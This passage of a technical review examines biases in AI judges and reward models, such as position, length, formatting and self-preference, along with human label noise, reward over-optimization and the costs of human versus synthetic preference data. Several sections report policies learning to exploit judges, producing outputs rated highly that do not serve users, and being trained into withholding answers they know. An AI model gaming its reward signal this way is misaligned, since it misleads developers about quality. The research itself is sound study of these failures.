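| Better answer opens by stating a race | 12.7% | 29.5% | 21.1% |

Across all 18 judges, overall scores ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge. Formatting was the most persistent problem for the stronger judges. The gender and race results are harder to interpret as prejudice, because an answer that opens with an irrelevant "I am a woman" is slightly odd, and a judge could reasonably mark it down for that.

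These scores also overstate the bias of the best judges, because some verdicts would change after any rewriting. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 correct verdicts became wrong and 291 wrong ones became correct, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504, or about 2 percentage points of accuracy. For GPT-3.5, 1,087 became wrong and 118 became correct, a net loss of nearly 22 points. The net figures may understate the bias, since the filtering kept pairs that a strong model could still judge correctly after the change, but the gap between the two models is far too large for the filter to have caused it.

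Accuracy on unaltered pairs was a poor guide to these weaknesses. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B each agreed with the human labels on 83% of those pairs. After the pairs were changed, one model got 11.4% of its previously correct pairs wrong, and the other 23.3%.

Zhou and colleagues did not train any policies with these judges, so their figures show which features a policy could exploit but not how much it would exploit them. The pairs are also designed to mislead the judges, with the attractive feature always on the worse answer. In ordinary data, a longer or better-formatted answer is often the better one, so a judge that favours it will often be right.

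### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge may also prefer answers that sound like its own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for an indirect form of this preference, where one model writes training data for a student model and a related model judges the student's answers. They defined three ways the writer and judge can be related: both are the same model, one was built from the other or its outputs, or both belong to the same family.

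In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained a separate copy of a small model, the student, on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other. For each student, the team compared the win rate its own teacher gave it with the average of that rate and the rival teacher's. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 10/50, or 20%. The leakage score is the mean of the two teachers' excesses.

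The table gives the scores for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over two sets of test questions.

| Relation between the data's writer and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
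| Same family, distant versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

For two equally good students, a score of 23.6% means that each would win about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other teacher. That difference is enough to reverse the ranking of many models. But the effect was absent between GPT-4o and Llama, whose scores were −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. Every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini. Because the score is calculated from the disagreement between two judges, it can't show whether Gemini favoured its own student or the other judges marked that student down.

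Teachers influenced the student much less through their labels than through their answers. When each teacher only chose between answers it had not written, and the student learned from those choices by DPO, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. The larger danger is therefore in evaluation, when the model that wrote the training answers also judges which training method worked. Sharma and colleagues' comparison had this weakness because GPT-4 was both the writer and the final judge.

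Style seems to account for much of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified a student's teacher 82% of the time. In a later run, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their content. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Direct self-preference, in which a judge scores its own work too highly, is harder to establish because a model that rates its own answers highly may simply write good answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to avoid this problem with a task that involves no writing. Ten recent models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, with their sources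 hidden.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. GPT-5.5's gap was 0.86 points and Kimi K2.6's was 1.09, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. When the team adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average self-preference fell to 0.003 points. Including those two judges raised it to 0.18, so the result depends partly on leaving them out. However, the team found no significant self-preference with all ten judges when it used a statistical model that let the effect vary from judge to judge.

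The judges scored the same selections 0.43 points higher when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to "another language model", regardless of who had actually made them. In a second experiment with research proposals, the rise was 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. A developer can easily avoid this bias by leaving the author out of the judge's prompt.

Chae and colleagues also cite Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. These doubts are a good reason to distrust older measurements that compared raw scores. They don't rule out a bias in ordinary labelling, because the story task removed the written style that Li and colleagues found carried the preference.

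Saito and colleagues noted that self-preference matters little when the policy writes both candidates, because neither answer is the judge's own. It could matter more in datasets that pool answers from many models, where the judge or a related model may have written some of them.

### Tasks on which the labels fail

An average agreement rate can also hide whole categories of bad labels. In *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a team at Tencent used GPT-3.5 to label answers to Chinese and English prompts. The model compared the answers in writing before scoring them, and it received each pair in both orders. People then checked 500 pairs from each main category. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the team also tried having GPT-3.5 first compare each answer's final result with a known solution.

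| Task | Accuracy of ordinary AI labels | Accuracy with final answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | not used |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 57% | not used |

On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5's ordinary labels were no better than guessing. It tended to favour detailed, attractive answers whether or not they were correct. With the correctness check, any correct answer beat any incorrect one, and two incorrect answers tied. GPT-3.5 then chose only between correct answers, and was instructed to consider their reasoning.

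The check raised the cost of labelling nine answers to a prompt from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan. This would have been well worth the money even if the original mistakes had been random. At 55.6% accuracy, the error rate e is 0.444, and by the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule a close call needs 81 times as many labels as it would with error-free labels, compared with 2.8 times at 80% accuracy. The method needs a reference solution, so it could not help with open questions or summaries.

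Human evaluators preferred the policy's answers more often after reinforcement learning on the weak labels than before, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points (11 of the 240 test prompts). The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect from labels that reward presentation over correctness.

Current models are far better at mathematics than GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Newer judges still have weak categories, though not always the same ones. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested seven small models on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. All seven made their fewest mistakes in mathematics. Qwen3-8B, answering without extended reasoning, was wrong on 28% of the mathematics pairs and 40% of those that tested coding or general knowledge. A developer therefore has to check a judge on each kind of task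 it will label.

### Votes, choices and quality

Some preference data comes from what users do, such as voting for an answer on a website. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have learned what earns those votes. They collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes, so that answers to popular questions weren't compared with answers to questions few people saw. They then asked models from four families to write answers aimed at each level.

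The team scored every answer for its logic, emotional appeal and expression, and trained predictors to recover the level from these scores. When a predictor trained on AI-written answers ranked other AI-written answers, its ranking had a correlation of 0.947 with their levels. On real answers the correlation was −0.073, so the ranking was almost unrelated to the levels.

The contrast between 0.947 and −0.073 is less dramatic than it looks. The "true" level of an AI-written answer was the level the model had been told to aim for, so the 0.947 shows only that the models were consistent. When the team used the same features to rank real answers directly, the correlation was only 0.359, because votes also depend on things that aren't in the text. It is fairer to compare −0.073 with 0.359 than with 0.947, but it is still well below 0.359.

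The models misjudged what users reward. When asked for a more engaging answer, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification, while the real answers with more votes tended to be more emotional and more vividly written. The models did no better when asked to rank the real answers. The correlations between their rankings and the votes ranged from −0.127 for ChatGPT to 0.182 for Claude.

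When Zhang and colleagues showed annotators an ordinary AI-written answer beside a human-written one, the annotators preferred the AI's answer in 60.4% of 134 comparisons, though they thought the human answer looked more human in 93%. Writing that gets fewer votes on a website can still be preferred in a side-by-side test, so the website votes don't show that the models had poor taste.

Engagement, annotators' choices and answer quality are three different targets. Votes reflect what caught the attention of the people who happened to see an answer, so a joke can beat a correct explanation. Annotators read both answers before choosing, but they may not check the facts. Judging whether an answer is correct and useful may require an expert, a reference solution or a test of the result. Annotators chose the Tencent policy's answers more often, although fewer of its answers were satisfactory.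 Datasets such as SHP infer preferences from Reddit votes, which reflect engagement, so an AI judge's low agreement with them does not by itself show that the judge is bad.

### How reliable the human labels are

Human labels are also a noisy standard. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports a study in which four people compared each of 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca, a small model. The fourth person agreed with the majority choice of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. GPT-3.5 agreed with it 60.5% of the time, so replacing a person with this 2023 model would have lowered agreement by about two points on these pairs.

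Disagreement between people puts a ceiling on how well any judge can score. Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better, and two people each find it with probability a, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If the two people agree on 75% of pairs, about the rate for the Reddit summaries in Google's experiment, then each labels about 85% of pairs correctly. A perfect judge would therefore agree with either person on only about 85% of pairs. A judge that agreed with one person on 90% of pairs would have to reproduce some of that person's mistakes.

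People also contradict themselves when they rate answers one at a time and then choose between two. Bansal and colleagues collected both ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers and choices between pairs. In 58% of comparisons, the ratings implied a different result from the direct choice. GPT-3.5 was about as inconsistent, at 59.4%. Many of these mismatches may not be reversals, because the team also counted cases where one method gave a tie and the other did not. The answers in the inconsistent pairs were also closer in quality. But the differences followed a pattern. People gave higher ratings to answers packed with information, but chose the more accurate answer when they saw two together.

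Whether people compare answers or rate them affects which training method appears to work better. Researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its pairwise choices, and used each to pick the best of several candidates. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference answer, the model trained on choices improved on the base model's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings.

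The evidence on whether people prefer longer answers is mixed. Saito and colleagues found that people tended to choose the longer reply in Anthropic's data. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between chosen and rejected answers, but the answers they used came from Alpaca and were limited to 128 tokens, which left less room for their lengths to differ. People also seem to trust a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in answers written assertively.

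Saito and colleagues define verbosity bias relative to human judgement, so an AI judge does not count as biased if it favours length as much as human labellers do. That definition works if the aim is only to replace human labellers. But a shared preference for length is still a fault when the aim is a better model, and comparing AI labels with human ones will not reveal it.

### Which biases a developer can reduce

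Asking the judge in both orders, as Google did, removes most of the effect of position but doubles the number of calls. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often position decides the verdict. Call that share of pairs s. With one call in random order, those pairs add pure noise. With two calls, the developer can spot them and drop them. On close calls, this makes the whole set more informative by a factor of

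1 / (1 − s)

The factor is about 1.2 for Google's large PaLM 2, where s was 18%, and about 2.3 for the extra-small one, where s was 56%. If judging were the only cost, a second call would be worth its price only when s is above one half. At the illustrative prices used earlier, two candidates cost as much as one judgement, so the second call raises the price of a pair by half and is worth it when s is above one third. With 16 candidates, it raises the price by only 11% and is worth it when s is above 0.1.

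Length bias needs a different remedy. Developers can adjust win rates statistically, as Google did, or train the judge on examples in which the attractive answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write incorrect answers that displayed one of the biases they studied, then trained a reward model to rank them below the correct answer. For a Llama 3.1 8B reward model, this reduced the share of correct verdicts lost to these biases from 31.2% with ordinary training to 9.3%. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 79.8% to 77.2%, a small loss if the judge will score a policy that has learned to exploit it.

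The training covered the same kinds of bias as the test, so it may not protect against others, and the results of Lai and colleagues suggest there are many. They had a large Qwen model rewrite wrong answers, read the target judge's explanations of its mistakes, and propose new biases that might explain them. This automated search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including a preference for novel information, and the biases raised error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 points on average. Some are probably noise, because the search kept any bias that raised the judge's error rate at all. But when the team used the method to build a harder test, four of five stronger judges scored at or below chance.

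Simple fixes work less well on a judge's bias towards answers from related models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a related model, and found that it wrongly favoured that answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 points. A prompt aimed at the bias left the gap at 18.3 points, while adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set cut it to 7.3. Using an unrelated judge avoids the problem more directly, provided the developer knows which models wrote the training data.

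A judge's internal computations may also contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the worse answer looks more attractive. The judges' verdicts were right 48.3% of the time. Averaging over both orders of the answers lowered this to 45.6%, because position bias had been masking some of the bias towards length. Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from the numbers a judge computes internally. The probe was right 84.6% of the time, with no change to the judges.

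Much of that improvement came from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. So the judges contained some information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

The probe's labels were also better than the judge's verdicts for training in this setting. Mukherjee and Sitaram used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on labels from each source, then tested it on held-out pairs. The policy ranked 46.3% of pairs correctly when trained on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. The test had only 80 pairs, and on a less adversarial benchmark the probe's advantage was under three points. The probe also needs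 some human labels and access to the judge's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

A developer can check whether a probe is likely to help by testing how well length alone predicts the human labels. The probe was most useful when length predicted them correctly at least 75% of the time. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where length had almost no predictive value, the probe scored 56.3% and the order-averaged verdict 58.2%. Removing the judges' internal representation of length eliminated their preference for longer answers but did not increase their agreement with people.

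## What happens when a policy is trained against an AI judge

A judge that labels a fixed set of pairs makes each of its mistakes once. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers at every step, and the policy moves towards whatever scores well. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the policy produces more answers of that kind, giving the judge more chances to repeat the mistake. A bias that looks small on a fixed test can therefore have a large effect in training, or it may never matter because the policy doesn't produce the answers the judge overrates.

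In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale built judges that agreed about equally well with a reference judge, then trained policies on the judges' scores. By the reference judge's standard, some of these policies kept improving and others got much worse.

### Training judges to copy a reference

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples for training Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores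 close to the reference's.

The team trained three small models as policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, here eight, and the judge scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. To track progress, the team had the reference judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

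Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the reference throughout so that the judges and the policies would be held to the same standard. It was also far cheaper than paying people, who at a dollar a label would have cost $164,000 for the judges' training data and $1,000 for each check of a policy. But this design can't show whether people would agree with gpt-oss-120b or detect any bias in the model.

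The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference on 738 test examples, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. On this scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, given the reference's grading criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
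| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, 4B, never shown the reference's reasoning | 85.1 | Failed to reach a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the reference's reasoning | 86.0 | Failed to reach a high level |

Most policies trained on non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but the reference judge's scores for them peaked and then dropped. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the drop, but none prevented it.

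With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose along with the training judge's, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The scores rose partly because the policies produced outputs that the judges rated highly but that didn't serve the user, so the reference judge's scores had also stopped measuring quality. Using another judge did not correct this. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge 89.6% and Google's far more capable Gemini 2.5 85.2%.

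### Why agreement did not predict the result

Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement in the table, 89.7, got worse. The two 4B reasoning judges were less than a point apart in agreement, but training against them had opposite results. A developer choosing among these judges by their test scores could easily have picked a bad one.

One reason is that a fixed test contains few of the answers that a policy will later write. Suppose a judge badly overrates a kind of answer that the policy initially writes one time in a thousand. A test set of 738 answers from that initial policy has a 48% chance of containing none of this kind. Under the formula behind DPO, the best policy multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If the flaw adds 0.7 to the reward and β is 0.1, the odds of the overrated answers rise about 1,100-fold, and they become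 about half of everything the policy writes.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on whose answers are in the test. Liu and colleagues trained and tested their judges on answers from a pool of other models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be misleading. A reward model trained only on other models' answers ranked 76.2% of pairs from those models correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. One trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63.0% of the other models' pairs correctly and 66.0% of the policy's. The first looks much better on an ordinary benchmark, yet training against reward models of that kind worked poorly and tended to lower the true reward later in training.

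Other experiments found that agreement is useful mainly for rejecting very weak judges. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial tasks, with a judge checking each answer against written criteria. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges about equally (F1 of about 0.76). A Qwen3 8B policy trained with Gemma as judge was among the best, while one that judged itself ended up worse than before training. Training with the weakest judge, which had an F1 of 0.54, also led to low scores. Three leading models supplied the final scores, and the only human check was by two experts, who reviewed 50 of one model's verdicts on the medical tasks and found no errors.

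*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, shows a similar pattern. Its scores roughly identified the worst reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies under PPO. Policies were significantly worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or was trained on different prompts.

### The over-optimization curve

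Researchers call this rise and fall over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI were the first to measure it carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They also used a model in place of people, in their case because human labels were too expensive. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized against those smaller models and tracked the "true" score.

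They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. With d for the square root of that divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the true gain was

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

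If a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the first formula, for example, the gain is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 candidates. Halving b would double both the peak gain and the d at which it occurs. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b, and more labels also led to higher true scores.

Over-optimization also occurs in methods that train a policy without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true score. Correcting for length did not help and might have made over-optimization worse.

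### Random errors slow training, systematic ones redirect it

Random error alone would not normally make the curve turn down. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with higher scores then selects partly for quality and partly for luck:

expected true gain = score gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

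If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of real improvement. The true gain never goes negative, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model failing on answers unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

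GRPO tolerates random errors for a similar reason. In Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, the useful part of the training signal shrinks by the factor

1 − (share of bad answers accepted) − (share of good answers rejected)

When both shares equal e, this is 1 − 2e, the same factor by which random flips shrink a majority among preference labels. In one of the surveyed studies, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, and to 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions.

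By contrast, an error the policy can learn to trigger can sharply reduce accuracy. In another surveyed experiment, on arithmetic, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studies models that reward themselves and finds that accepting wrong answers does much more damage than rejecting right ones at the same overall error rate.

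*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that a few systematic errors by the judge can train a policy to withhold answers it knows. In 814 training runs, models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. One set of 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those twelve correct answers. When tested after training on questions it had not trained on, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known.

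To check that these verdicts were the cause, the researchers took a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key, and changed only its verdicts on the twelve by hand. The refusal rate was 5% when the grader accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected them. Mistakes without a pattern hardly carried over to new questions. When a grader accepted 35% of wrong answers by an arbitrary rule, the trained models' wrong answers passed 83% to 85% of the time on training questions, but only 35% to 36% of the time on new ones.

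Buying more labels helps with the first kind of error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the work of Gao's team to the number of labelled pairs, n. With D for the permitted KL divergence, they found that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log n, D))

The smaller of log n and D sets the limit. Increasing the number of labels from 30,000 to 300,000 raises log n from 10.3 to 12.6. Ignoring constants, the policy can then move about 22% further from its starting point, for about 11% more gain. The same trend appeared when random error had changed 33.6% of the labels. These tests selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and a model again supplied the true scores. If the labeller is biased, the extra optimization that more labels allow moves the policy towards the labeller's preferences.

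### What else makes a judge a good teacher

A policy can learn slowly from a judge that ranks every answer correctly. Suppose two reward models put four answers in the same order, but one scores them 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and the other scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Their accuracy is identical, but the second model's scores are so close together that they give the policy very little signal to favor the best answer over the worst.

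Razin and colleagues call this spread reward variance, and prove that training must be slow when it is low for the answers a policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time doubles when the variance falls to an eighth of its value. In an experiment with a small Pythia model, they moved the true scores closer together without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones, the best of which ranked the policy's answers correctly in only 66% of pairs.

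Accuracy still matters in longer training runs, because a less accurate reward model reaches its peak sooner and can then make the policy worse. After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the true gain, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94, though these figures come from only a few reward models. Reward variance also depends on the policy, because answers that one policy produces often may be rare for another. No single reward model is therefore best for every policy.

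Some of the judge's errors may even help training. According to the theory in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a policy can get stuck writing mediocre answers that score moderately well, so a judge that scores them too low can speed up learning. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes make little difference.

The format of the judge's score affects the spread too. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties, which helps because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings led to better test scores in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts. Most of the improvements were small, often under 0.02, with the policies' scores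 ranging from 0.16 to 0.59.

### How much hardware the judge needs

Labelling a fixed dataset is a one-off expense, but a judge used during reinforcement learning has to keep up with the policy. Liu and colleagues used four machines, each with eight A100 GPUs, to generate the policy's answers and update it. They set aside four more just to run the reasoning judge. Labelling therefore took as much hardware as generation and training put together. Over 120 hours, each half came to

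32 GPUs × 120 hours = 3,840 GPU-hours

Building a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, based on the reported training times, so running it for one policy used more than twice as many GPU-hours as building it. These figures count reserved GPUs, which may not have been busy all the time.

The 8B reasoning judge uses a lot of compute because it writes an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per score. Versions that averaged 200 and 43 tokens used less, but policies trained against them did worse according to the reference judge, and the shortest reasoning gave the worst results. Comparing answers in pairs takes even more compute, since eight answers need 28 comparisons but only eight separate scores. Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware.

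Some judges use less compute than this. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the judge used one of five GPUs. Training took 11.7 hours, compared with 8.8 hours on four GPUs without a judge, an increase of 33% in time and 66% in GPU-hours. Plesner and colleagues found that Gemma 4 26B took about half a second on one H100 GPU to grade a medical answer, or 14 GPU-hours for 96,000 answers. Better scheduling can also shorten training. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a system that scores finished answers while the policy is still writing others, which made training steps 1.18 to 1.48 times as fast.

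### Remedies and their limits

Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model has done little to prevent over-optimization in these experiments. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths with their 14B non-reasoning judge, and the policy over-optimized with all of them. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty worked like stopping early and didn't raise the true score available at a given distance from the starting model. Stopping early can work, but the developer needs a measure other than the training judge's score to know when to stop, because that score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

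Training the judge on the reference judge's reasoning kept the reference's scores rising, but this requires a reference model whose reasoning is visible and doesn't protect against faults in the reference. Liu's team rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to stop it from approving the unhelpful outputs, without success.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Yue and Vance had five judges vote, and the majority still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former capitals. The resulting models refused questions about 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes.

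Yue and Vance found that a judge was unnecessary for questions with short factual answers. They rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its samples from before training agreed on, and for abstaining when those samples disagreed. This did about as well as training with the answer key and preserved about nine in ten of the former capitals. This kind of voting doesn't work for open-ended writing, which has no single answer.

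Another approach is to make the judge answer the question itself before it sees a candidate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), this cut the share of wrong answers that a judge approved from 71.9% to 1.2%. It may help less with open-ended requests. For difficult prompts, Arena-Hard already instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates. A Llama policy trained on a pairwise reasoning judge still scored 86.2% on these prompts, close to the 86.8% scored by OpenAI's o3, and again its outputs exploited the judge.

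A developer can also collect new labels during training and use them to update the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula from Gao's team predicts that each doubling of the number of updates adds the same amount to the final true score, though they did not test this. New labels train the reward model on the kinds of answer the policy has started to write. But if the same AI judge supplies them, each update repeats that judge's biases.

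## What a fixed sum buys in human or synthetic data

In Google's experiment, people and an AI judge labelled the same pairs of answers, so the price of a label had no effect on the result. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared equal spending on human data and on synthetic data, which models both write and label. The study spent between $100 and $1,000 on each kind of data, and also tried a $13,000 budget for human data alone.

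Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the team tested both. But its results stopped improving early. Nearly all of its cost came from asking an AI judge about each pair 32 times.

### How the team spent the money

The Georgia Tech team trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarizing Reddit posts. For helpfulness, the human data came from three existing collections: Anthropic's dialogue data, SHP, and HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared AI answers under explicit guidelines. For summaries, it came from comparisons that OpenAI published in 2020. The team priced each human pair at $1.30, their estimate of the cost of commissioning similar data today.

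An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote the synthetic data. For helpfulness, it took on a random persona, wrote both sides of a short conversation, and then wrote two candidates for the assistant's last reply. For summarization, it wrote a Reddit-style post and two summaries. Qwen3-32B compared each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. A finished pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization.

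| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The team first trained each policy to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored each policy by comparing its answers to 2,048 test prompts with the preferred answers in the Anthropic and OpenAI test sets. The team trained every policy twice on different samples of data, and the two runs gave curves of the same shape.

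### An early plateau and a late rise

On helpfulness, most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rates of the Llama and Qwen policies levelled off, and Olmo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget. Policies trained on HelpSteer3, the human data, stayed close to the untrained models up to $1,000. At $13,000, the Llama and Qwen policies passed the best results from synthetic data, but the Olmo policy did not. The team tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up well before $13,000.

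On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. The Llama policy reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with a peak of 72% on synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human pairs, then recovered to 42% after 6,000. It reached 53% after 12,000 pairs, which cost $15,600, but a few hundred dollars of synthetic data achieved more. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small amount of training damaged a skill Qwen already had. The other two models could barely summarize at the start, so they had little skill to damage.

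Synthetic data seems to have been ahead on summarization even at a similar number of pairs, so price alone does not explain these results. For summarization, $200 buys about 10,000 synthetic pairs, roughly the number in the human data, and most of the gains from synthetic data had come by that point.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the plateau to the quality of the synthetic data, since one small model wrote all of it and one judge labelled it. They also found that whenever the win rate of a policy trained on synthetic data moved by more than a point, the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence moved in the opposite direction. For Olmo, this share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as the win rate fell. A developer can therefore watch for decline by checking for unfinished answers on a fixed set of prompts, without paying for a judge, although a steady share does not prove that more training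 is safe.

### Why mixing the sources failed

The team also divided $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. They chose these splits because a human helpfulness pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one. Even with 90% of the budget spent on human data, they would have 14 synthetic pairs for every human pair.

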